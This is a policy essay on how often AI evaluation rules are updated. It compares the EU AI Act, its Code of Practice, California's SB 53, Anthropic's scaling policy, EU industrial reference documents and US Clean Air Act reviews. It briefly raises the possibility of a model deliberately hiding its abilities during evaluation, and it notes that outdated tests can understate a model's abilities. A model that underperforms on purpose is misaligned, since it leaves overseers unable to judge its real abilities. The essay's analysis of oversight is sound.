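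According to Mondaq's *Winter AI Wrap*, the Commission proposed in late 2025 to delay the duties for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. Parliament and the Council had to agree before 2 August 2026, or the original rules would have applied. The amendment came into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline, so companies had spent months preparing for a date that might change.

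Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Defer And Clarify Obligations* lists late standards, late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities among the EU's official reasons for the postponement. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, however, presents the postponement mainly as a way to get the necessary standards and support measures in place.

The duties for the most capable models started on time, although the Code was about two months late. The Code kept closer to schedule than the standards did, but it was also a smaller task. Its safety chapter had to suit perhaps a dozen companies that already ran their own evaluations, while the standards had to work for thousands of firms in many sectors. The contrast still shows the danger of making a duty depend on a finished standard, because the EU postponed the duty when the standard was late.

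### American states and public institutes

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, regulates developers mainly by making them publish their own rules. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks and how it takes account of national and international standards and industry best practice. It must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

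The law does not require state-of-the-art tests, and no state body decides which tests are good enough. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, such as which models count as frontier models, and the legislature then decides. The AI Act has no comparable scheduled review of its 10^25 threshold, but it lets the Commission change that number, while the Department can only recommend changes.

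New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so there is no record yet of how it works. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and called for a national framework that would override many of them, according to Mondaq. A state that expects its AI law to be challenged in court may be reluctant to reopen the law every year.

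Public institutes can revise their work much faster because no company's legal position depends on it. Within about three months, the UK's AI Security Institute revised its estimate of how fast models' hacking abilities grow. In the United States, the standards agency NIST published draft guidelines on preventing the misuse of powerful models in July 2024 and a second draft in January 2025. The US institute that tests models has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and its mission, according to interface, includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation". An institute's advice can therefore change when its government changes, as well as when the science does.

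The EU's Code gives such work one way to gain some legal weight. When signatories list possible risks, they must consider relevant information from bodies that the AI Office has endorsed for this purpose. Samwald and colleagues give the international network of AI safety institutes as an example. There is no equivalent rule for evaluation methods.

### Developers' own policies

AI developers revise their own policies much more often than any legislature or standards body has revised its rules. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will apply as its models become more capable, in September 2023. The policy had reached its fifth version by February 2026, an average of one new version about every seven months.

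The February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy was more current but also less strict, because it dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A company that revises its own rules can adapt them to better tests, but it can just as quickly remove a commitment that has become burdensome. A law like SB 53 would not prevent this, since it requires the developer to publish and explain a change but sets no minimum level of safeguards.

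The EU's Code goes a little further. Signatories, who include Anthropic, may proceed with a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable, and their frameworks must stay at least state of the art. But each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, which it must justify to the AI Office. A change that only made the criteria easier to meet would be hard to justify as state of the art. Whether the AI Office would object depends on enforcement, and the Commission has been able to impose fines only since August.

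### The intervals so far

The table compares what each instrument promises with what had happened by late November 2026.

| Instrument | Who can update it | Promised interval | Actual interval so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, duty to evaluate (Article 55) | Parliament and Council | none | no change reported in over two years |
| AI Act, 10^25 threshold | Commission | none | unchanged in July 2026, after two years |
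| Code of Practice, safety chapter | AI Office organises the review, companies sign again | review at least every two years | no new version after 16 months |
| AI Office guidance on the Code | AI Office and Commission | none | August and October 2026, about 13 and 15 months after the Code |
| Model Reports under the Code | developer | at least every six months for the most capable models | reports go to the AI Office, with at most a summary made public |
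| Harmonised standards for high-risk AI | CEN and CENELEC | first due April 2025 | late, and duties moved by 12 to 16 months |
| SB 53, developers' frameworks | developer | review at least once a year | first full year ends in January 2027 |
| SB 53, definitions | California legislature, on its technology department's advice | advice every year | first advice due January 2027 |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic | set by the company itself | about seven months on average, 2023 to February 2026 |

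## Whether a reference-document process could keep pace with AI evaluation

Suppose the length of task the best AI models can complete doubles every four months, which is close to recent estimates for software and hacking. A BREF review that takes the four years allowed by Article 13 of the IED would span twelve doublings, so by the end the best models could complete tasks 4,096 times as long as at the start. In the six months the forum has to give its opinion, the length would grow by a factor of about 2.8.

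These figures are only an illustration, because the trend may not continue for four years, but they help to work out how hard a test would have to be. A set of tasks has eight times headroom if its longest tasks are eight times as long as the best model can manage. Eight is three doublings, so the set lasts a year. If the best model can do tasks that take a person 16 hours, the longest tasks have to take 128 hours, or more than three working weeks. To last through a four-year review, the set would need tasks of 65,536 hours, about 33 years of full-time work, and nobody could pay an expert to attempt such a task and record the time.

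The delay after the experts finish is also a problem. If the forum takes its six months, and the vote, adoption and translation take seven more, as they did for foundries, publication comes 13 months after the final meeting. Task length would grow about 9.5 times in that period, so a test that had eight times headroom at the final meeting would have none left a month before publication.

The table repeats the calculation for slower trends.

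| Task length doubles every | Growth in a four-year review | Growth in a six-month opinion stage | Life of a test with eight times headroom | Life left after 13 months of opinion, vote and publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4,096 times | 2.8 times | 12 months | none |
| 7 months | about 116 times | 1.8 times | 21 months | 8 months |
| 12 months | 16 times | 1.4 times | 36 months | 23 months |

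A slower trend would make the test last longer, but the doubling time would have to rise to 16 months for it to last four years. A rule-maker also can't tell in advance which row of the table will apply. The UK's AI Security Institute cut its estimate of the doubling time for hacking tasks from eight months to 4.7 within about three months. And slower progress wouldn't fix faulty tasks, which were the reason OpenAI stopped recommending SWE-bench Pro after about five months.

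The arithmetic overstates the difficulty in one respect. The tests that most need updating are those a developer uses to argue that a model can't do something. Once a model can break into a small company's network, for instance, testing it on harder break-ins adds little, and the developer has to show instead that its safeguards work.

### How a model differs from a sinter plant

If a steelworks in 2030 still has a dust limit from 2012 and an inspector measures 12 milligrams, that measurement is still accurate. The old limit is too lax, but everyone can see by how much and calculate the extra tonnes of dust.

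An old AI test can give a wrong result. If an evaluator uses a scaffold from two years ago, the model may fail tasks that it would complete with current tools, and the developer can then report the failure as evidence of safety. A middling score that looks informative is more deceptive than a score of 100%, which is a visible warning that the test is saturated. An old emission limit is nearly always better than no limit, but a legal requirement to run one particular old test could be worse than no requirement, because a developer that passed it could claim to have done its duty.

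Factories are also easier to compare than AI developers. A working group can draw on hundreds of plants, and inspectors can measure each one's chimney emissions independently. The EU's AI code was written for 5 to 15 companies. Some US limits are based on the best-performing 12% of plants, or on the best five when there are fewer than 30. Under that rule, the best five AI developers could be the whole industry. Developers also hold the evidence on their own servers, and an outside evaluator needs their permission to test the version of a model with the fewest safeguards.

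Two differences make the AI case easier. First, developers need less time to comply than the four years given to industrial plants, because a new test requires no construction. METR's full procedure takes at least one to two weeks, and the AI code treats 20 business days as enough for most methods. Second, developers release new models every few months, and each would have to meet the current rules from its first day, as a new plant does.

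Openness is harder for AI tests than for industrial techniques. A BREF can describe a filter in full, and the more plants that copy it, the better. If a reference document published the tasks of an AI test, the answers would soon be in the training data, and a set of hacking tasks could help real attackers. An AI reference document could explain how to build and run a good test, but the tasks themselves would have to stay with a few trusted people.

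### Eight-year reviews under the US Clean Air Act

People who think no such process could keep up can point out that governments fall behind even when the science moves slowly. The United States has a firmer eight-year cycle than the EU, where the IED only requires the Commission to aim for eight years. Since 1990, the US Clean Air Act has required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set limits on toxic air pollutants for each type of industry, based on what the best-controlled plants achieve. The EPA must review each set of limits at least every eight years and, if necessary, revise it to reflect new techniques.

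The EPA has missed most of these deadlines. An audit by its Office of Inspector General, *The EPA Needs to Develop a Strategy to Complete Overdue Residual Risk* (2022), found that 93 of the 169 industry categories had an overdue review on 1 November 2021. In 42 of them the review was at least five years late, and in 65 the EPA had not started it.

The EPA divides a review into nine phases, which together take 34 to 74 months. Most of the variation comes from the phase in which the agency asks plants for more information, which can take anywhere from zero to 28 months. In the last four phases, staff draft a proposal and have it approved, publish it for comment, answer the comments, and then draft the final rule and have that approved. These phases take 24 to 31 months even when the technical work is finished, so better or faster science can't shorten them. If the length of the tasks AI models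 can complete doubled every four months, it would grow 64-fold in 24 months.

Understaffing is part of the explanation, but nobody knows how large a part. About 50 people worked on these reviews and related matters in 2020 and 2021. The Inspector General found that the EPA had never calculated how many people it needed.

New knowledge about a danger did not reliably lead to a new review either. The EPA classified chloroprene, an industrial chemical, as a likely carcinogen in 2010 and ethylene oxide, used to sterilise medical equipment, as a carcinogen in 2016. By May 2021 it had not carried out new reviews for most of the industries that emit them, because reviewing an industry again was a separate decision that competed with the agency's other work. An AI regulator could likewise have staff who know that a test no longer works while its rules still refer to that test.

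Plants that burn hazardous waste are an extreme case. *Blue Ridge Environmental Defense League v. Regan* (2024), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, recounts that the EPA issued limits for some of these plants in 1999, and that an appeals court struck them down in 2001 because they were weaker than the Act demands. The agency issued new limits in 2005 and revised them in 2008. After another legal challenge, it agreed in 2009 to reconsider them, but by December 2024 it had not replaced them. The first eight-year review had been due by October 2016 at the latest. Environmental groups sued in 2022, seeking a final rule within 18 months of the court's order. The EPA asked for time until August 2026, but the judge ordered it to finish by 31 December 2025, more than nine years after the review was due.

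During the review, the EPA discovered that the plants probably emitted listed pollutants for which they had no limits. It could not leave these for later, because the D.C. Circuit (2020), the federal appeals court in Washington, had ruled that an eight-year review must cover every listed pollutant that an industry emits. The EPA therefore had to send the plants' owners two further surveys. The ruling closes a serious gap in protection, but it makes every review bigger. An AI regulator would face the same choice between covering all the risks and finishing on time.

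Lawsuits got the EPA to complete reviews. Between 2015 and November 2021, the agency finished combined reviews of technology and remaining health risk for 55 industry categories, all but one under a court order or settlement. Private groups in the United States can sue the agency over a missed deadline, whereas Article 13 of the IED sets no consequence for missing one. But the groups that sue then largely decide which industries are reviewed first, and those industries are not necessarily the most dangerous.

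Court-ordered deadlines can also slip. Much of the Clean Air Act requires periodic reviews, including one every five years for national air quality standards, according to *The EPA's Dereliction of Duty*, an article from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation. The EPA had a court-ordered deadline of November 2028 for one of these standards, on nitrogen oxides. E&E News' *Major EPA air rule kicked to Trump's successor* reports that the agency and the environmental groups have agreed to move that deadline to 2029.

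Some reviews do lead to new rules. In *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2026), published on 1 April, the EPA completed a review for smaller chemical plants and added requirements to find and repair leaks.

The American record is strong evidence against putting AI tests into binding rules. An agency that has to defend every number in court will write rules slowly, and a deadline alone won't change that. The record is less relevant to a body that only advises on methods, because companies have much less reason to sue over advice.

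### Deadlines, partial reviews and forward plans

The EU's 2024 reforms included a four-year limit on BREF reviews. A six-month limit for updating AI test methods would suit the subject better, but an overworked body would probably miss it. The consequence of missing the limit matters more than its length. In 2024 the European Environmental Bureau wanted tighter emission limits to apply automatically if a BREF review ran late, so that industry would no longer gain from delay. A regulator could do something similar for AI by giving each test an expiry date. After, say, 12 months, a developer could no longer cite a good result from that test as evidence that a model was safe, unless the responsible body had renewed the test.

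Expiry would be a bad rule for emission limits, since a plant whose limit had lapsed could emit without limit. It would work better for AI tests because the duty to evaluate would remain, and the developer would have to find a newer test or explain why the old one still worked. However, a slow regulator could leave developers with no accepted test for a while, and they would have to justify every choice of method themselves.

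Partial reviews, which the Commission's draft guidance allows, would also suit AI. Hacking tests can go out of date within months, while a laboratory trial with novices takes most of a year to run and publish, so one group could update the hacking methods without waiting for the biologists. But a partial review under the IED would still need the forum's opinion, the committee's vote and the translations. These stages alone take 13 months, longer than the life of the test in the opening example, so partial reviews would help only if updates to methods skipped them. The group might also keep refining the tests that are easy to score and put off the difficult ones.

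The transformation plans that the Commission now wants to abolish would be more useful for AI than for steel. Before training its next model, a developer could be required to write down which of its tests it expected the model to saturate and what it would use instead. That would give outside evaluators time to build harder tasks or recruit people for a trial. The plan would cover perhaps a year, and the next release would show whether the company had followed it, whereas a steelmaker's plan runs to 2050, so nobody can say for decades whether it was honest. Developers would have a fair commercial objection to revealing when they intend to train a new model, but they could send the plan to the regulator without publishing it.

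### Aims in the law and methods from a standing body

A reference document could keep up if it left out the specific tests. The binding text would contain only requirements that age slowly: results must be reproducible, evaluators must try as hard to bring out a model's abilities as a real attacker would, and outsiders must be able to check the work. A permanent body would publish and keep updating a list of methods that currently meet those requirements. The EU's AI code already has the first of these two parts. Public bodies have also shown that they can work at the necessary speed when they don't have to change a binding text. For example, the AI Office published guidance 17 days after explaining it at a meeting.

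Under the preamble to the European Union's 2024 directive, levels for things like energy and material use should be binding only where processes are very similar across the EU and the data are "sufficiently robust". Where performance depends heavily on a plant's circumstances, the conclusions on best available techniques should contain only indicative benchmarks, which operators include in their management systems. AI evaluation belongs in this second group, because scores depend on the scaffold, the token limit and the model's training data, and there are only a few companies to compare. By the EU's standard, a list of AI test methods should therefore guide developers without fixing a pass mark.

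INCITE, the EU's centre for new industrial techniques, is the closest existing model for such a body. Its AI counterpart would collect new tests, have someone other than their authors run them, check them for broken tasks, and report how much headroom each one had left. It would have to work faster than INCITE, whose first annual report came out almost two years after the centre opened. Even annual reports would be too slow if a good test stayed useful for about a year. The body also could not depend on voluntary submissions from companies, because a developer has little reason to submit a test that makes its own model look dangerous.

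The harder problem is legal effect. INCITE's findings don't bind anyone, and a list of AI tests with no legal effect could be equally easy to ignore. If the list were binding, the body would be making law every few weeks without a vote. One workable compromise would treat additions and removals differently:

- A developer that uses a method on the list does not have to justify its choice.
- A developer may use another method if it explains why that method is at least as good.
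- Once the body removes a method, developers can't cite new results from it as evidence of safety.

Removing a test quickly is more important than adding one quickly. When METR warned in May 2026 that its highest measurements were unreliable, anyone who read the notice could act on it that day. A public body with the power to remove tests quickly could have given such a notice legal force more than six months before METR published an update with longer tasks. Developers could still have used other methods in the meantime, including their own.

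### Best available techniques for smart meters

The EU has already tried to transfer the idea of best available techniques from pollution to smart metering, where the threat changes. A smart meter records a household's electricity use at short intervals and sends the readings to the network or the supplier. The readings can reveal when people are at home, and an attacker might tamper with the meter. In 2012 the Commission recommended data protection rules for these systems. The recommendation, reproduced by EU Monitor, refers to guidance from Europe's data protection authorities for identifying and developing "best available techniques" to keep the data safe.

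The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2012), noted that the expert group consisted mainly of industry representatives, with some members from civil society and consumer groups. Companies would also be free to choose whether to use the group's template for assessing privacy risks. The supervisor found this insufficient. According to Agence Europe's *Smart meters and privacy*, it wanted the EU to require the best available techniques for collecting as little data as possible.

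Two years later, the European Commission (2014) was monitoring the continuing development of a security framework that would include best available techniques for each of the minimum functions it had recommended for smart meters in 2012. The data protection authorities had by then given two opinions on the privacy template. In its proposals for new electricity laws, the Commission again required the best available techniques for security and data protection, as Fratini (2018) describes. Lawmakers could therefore repeat the phrase without knowing which techniques it would cover.

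A different group, which worked on standards, wrote detailed security requirements that a laboratory could test. The technical specification *Protection Profile for Smart Meter* dates from 2022, ten years after the recommendation. The group had started from several member states' existing security requirements and worked out a generic minimum valid for most of them. It then translated the part about the meters themselves into the language of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of computer products.

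A group that needs broad agreement would be expected to settle on a minimum that most countries can accept, which is quite different from the best available technique. That may well have been the right choice for a device that stays on a wall for many years. It would be a poor result for AI evaluation, because the weakest test that every developer accepts is likely to be too easy for the best models already.

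The smart-meter case is only a partial guide, because the specification and the work on best available techniques were separate projects, so the ten years can't be blamed on the reference-document method. The case does suggest that a non-binding process isn't automatically quick, since nobody had to defend the 2012 recommendation in court and detailed requirements still took a long time. A standing body for AI would need its own staff and a publication schedule, since an expert group that meets when its members have time would probably be slow too.

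### A duty to do the best achievable

A third position is that the document doesn't need to keep up. Once the 2024 directive's new rule on emission limits applies to a plant, the authority must set the strictest limit that the plant can achieve, so even an old BREF can lead to lower emissions. Lawmakers could likewise require each developer to carry out the best evaluation achievable at the time. The developer knows its model better than any committee, and it would have to justify doing anything less. No one would need to revise the duty, because the best achievable evaluation would change as methods improved. The AI Act's phrase "state of the art" already works roughly like this.

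The industrial rule still depends on a document, because the operator has to justify its limit against a range that a working group has agreed on. AI evaluation has no such range, so if a developer claims to have done the best evaluation achievable, the regulator has nothing to compare the claim with.

American law offers a way to make the comparison without a committee of experts. Under the Clean Air Act, a new plant must control emissions at least as well as the best-controlled similar plant does in practice. Developers could likewise have to evaluate each new AI model at least as thoroughly as any developer has evaluated a similar one. The AI Office could learn what the best evaluations involve from the reports it receives from every company that has signed the EU's code, so it would not need to send out several hundred questionnaires.

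Suppose one developer lets its model use 2.5 million tokens on each hacking task, and another allows 10 million and finds that its model succeeds much more often. The next developer with a similar model would have to allow at least 10 million, unless it showed that a lower limit gave the same result. The regulator could compare the number of attempts, the length of testing and the access given to outsiders in the same way.

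The rule faces two serious objections. Effort is only a rough measure of quality, since a company could spend a lot of money running a bad test many times. The rule would also penalise thoroughness, because a developer that tried harder would raise the minimum for its own next model. A company with an excellent dust filter has a similar complaint, but its competitors may have to buy the same filter. The US formula softens the effect for existing plants by averaging over the best performers, but a handful of AI developers could more easily hold the average down together.

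A duty to do the best achievable has another weakness, which no formula would fix. The best achievable test of whether a model is deliberately hiding its abilities may leave everyone as uncertain as before, whereas the strictest dust limit a plant can meet still removes a known quantity of dust. Environmental law also has a backstop for cases where the best technique isn't good enough. In the EU, an authority must go beyond BAT if the local air would otherwise fail a quality standard. In the United States, the EPA must review once the risk that remains after larger plants have installed the required controls. It generally considers that risk too high if the most exposed person's chance of developing cancer is 100 in a million or more, and takes no further action if the chance is no higher than one in a million.

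AI law has nothing as definite as this. Under the EU's code, each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. A fixed number would be hard to justify, because nobody can estimate the chance that a model will help cause a catastrophe as accurately as toxicologists can estimate the effect of breathing a chemical. But lawmakers could adopt the principle without the number, by requiring developers to protect a model as though it had a dangerous ability if the best available evaluation can't rule that ability out.

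This backstop would also make the pace of testing less important. A developer with an out-of-date test would have to pay for stronger safeguards, and could avoid the expense only by finding a better test. Companies would dislike the backstop because they would sometimes have to guard a harmless model as carefully as a dangerous one.

### What speed would cost

The most obvious drawback is a loss of legal certainty. A developer might finish testing in March with a method on the list, only for the regulator to remove that method in April, before the model's planned release in May. Plant operators get four years to adapt because they have to pay for equipment that lasts for decades. A developer would have to pay for a few more weeks of tests, so it needs much less protection. For instance, the list in force when testing began could apply for three months. Task length would grow by a factor of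 about 1.7 in that time if it doubled every four months. The regulator would need an exception for any test that turned out to understate a danger, because otherwise a company could start testing early to keep an easier method.

Outside scrutiny would be harder to preserve. In the United States, publishing a proposed rule and collecting comments takes about three months, and answering them takes another three to five. If task length doubles every four months, it would grow 2.8 to 4 times in those roughly six to eight months. Comments catch mistakes, which are common in AI tests. If a regulator had made SWE-bench Pro compulsory as quickly as OpenAI recommended it, every developer would have had to run a test with many broken tasks.

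The regulator could publish a new method at once, invite comments afterwards, and correct the method if someone finds a fault. This would be reckless for a rule that makes a factory buy a filter, but a badly chosen test does relatively little harm as long as the developer runs others as well. The test tasks would be harder to check, because outsiders wouldn't be allowed to see them. Non-disclosure agreements like those in the 2024 directive would allow some independent checking, though by far fewer people than would read a public draft.

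It is less clear that a faster process would be easier for industry to capture, since environmental groups complain that industry dominates the Seville process even though it is slow. The European Environmental Bureau lists seven countries whose delegations to the inorganic chemicals review included people from the regulated industry. It wants conflict-of-interest rules, with exceptions for research institutes and for consultants who don't work only for industry. It also wants consensus to mean agreement between interest groups, so that a side can't win just by having the most delegates. A body that assesses AI tests could easily adopt these proposals, with companies that build AI models as one interest group among several.

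Under such rules, developers would keep their main advantage, control of access to the models. An independent evaluator who wants to test the next model has a reason to stay on good terms with its developer, and OpenAI had the right to approve what METR published about GPT-5.6 Sol. A public body would need a legal right to test models itself, as an inspector has a right to measure a chimney's emissions. It would also have to pay enough to keep staff whom the developers want to hire.

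Frequent updates would be hardest on small organisations. Small environmental groups already struggle to follow BREF reviews, which are much slower. If a regulator changed its list of AI tests every few weeks, the developers' staff could easily keep track, but a civil society group or a small university team would probably miss most of the changes. The regulator could help by publishing a short reason for each change and naming whoever proposed it, so that people could still find out six months later who had asked for a test to be removed.
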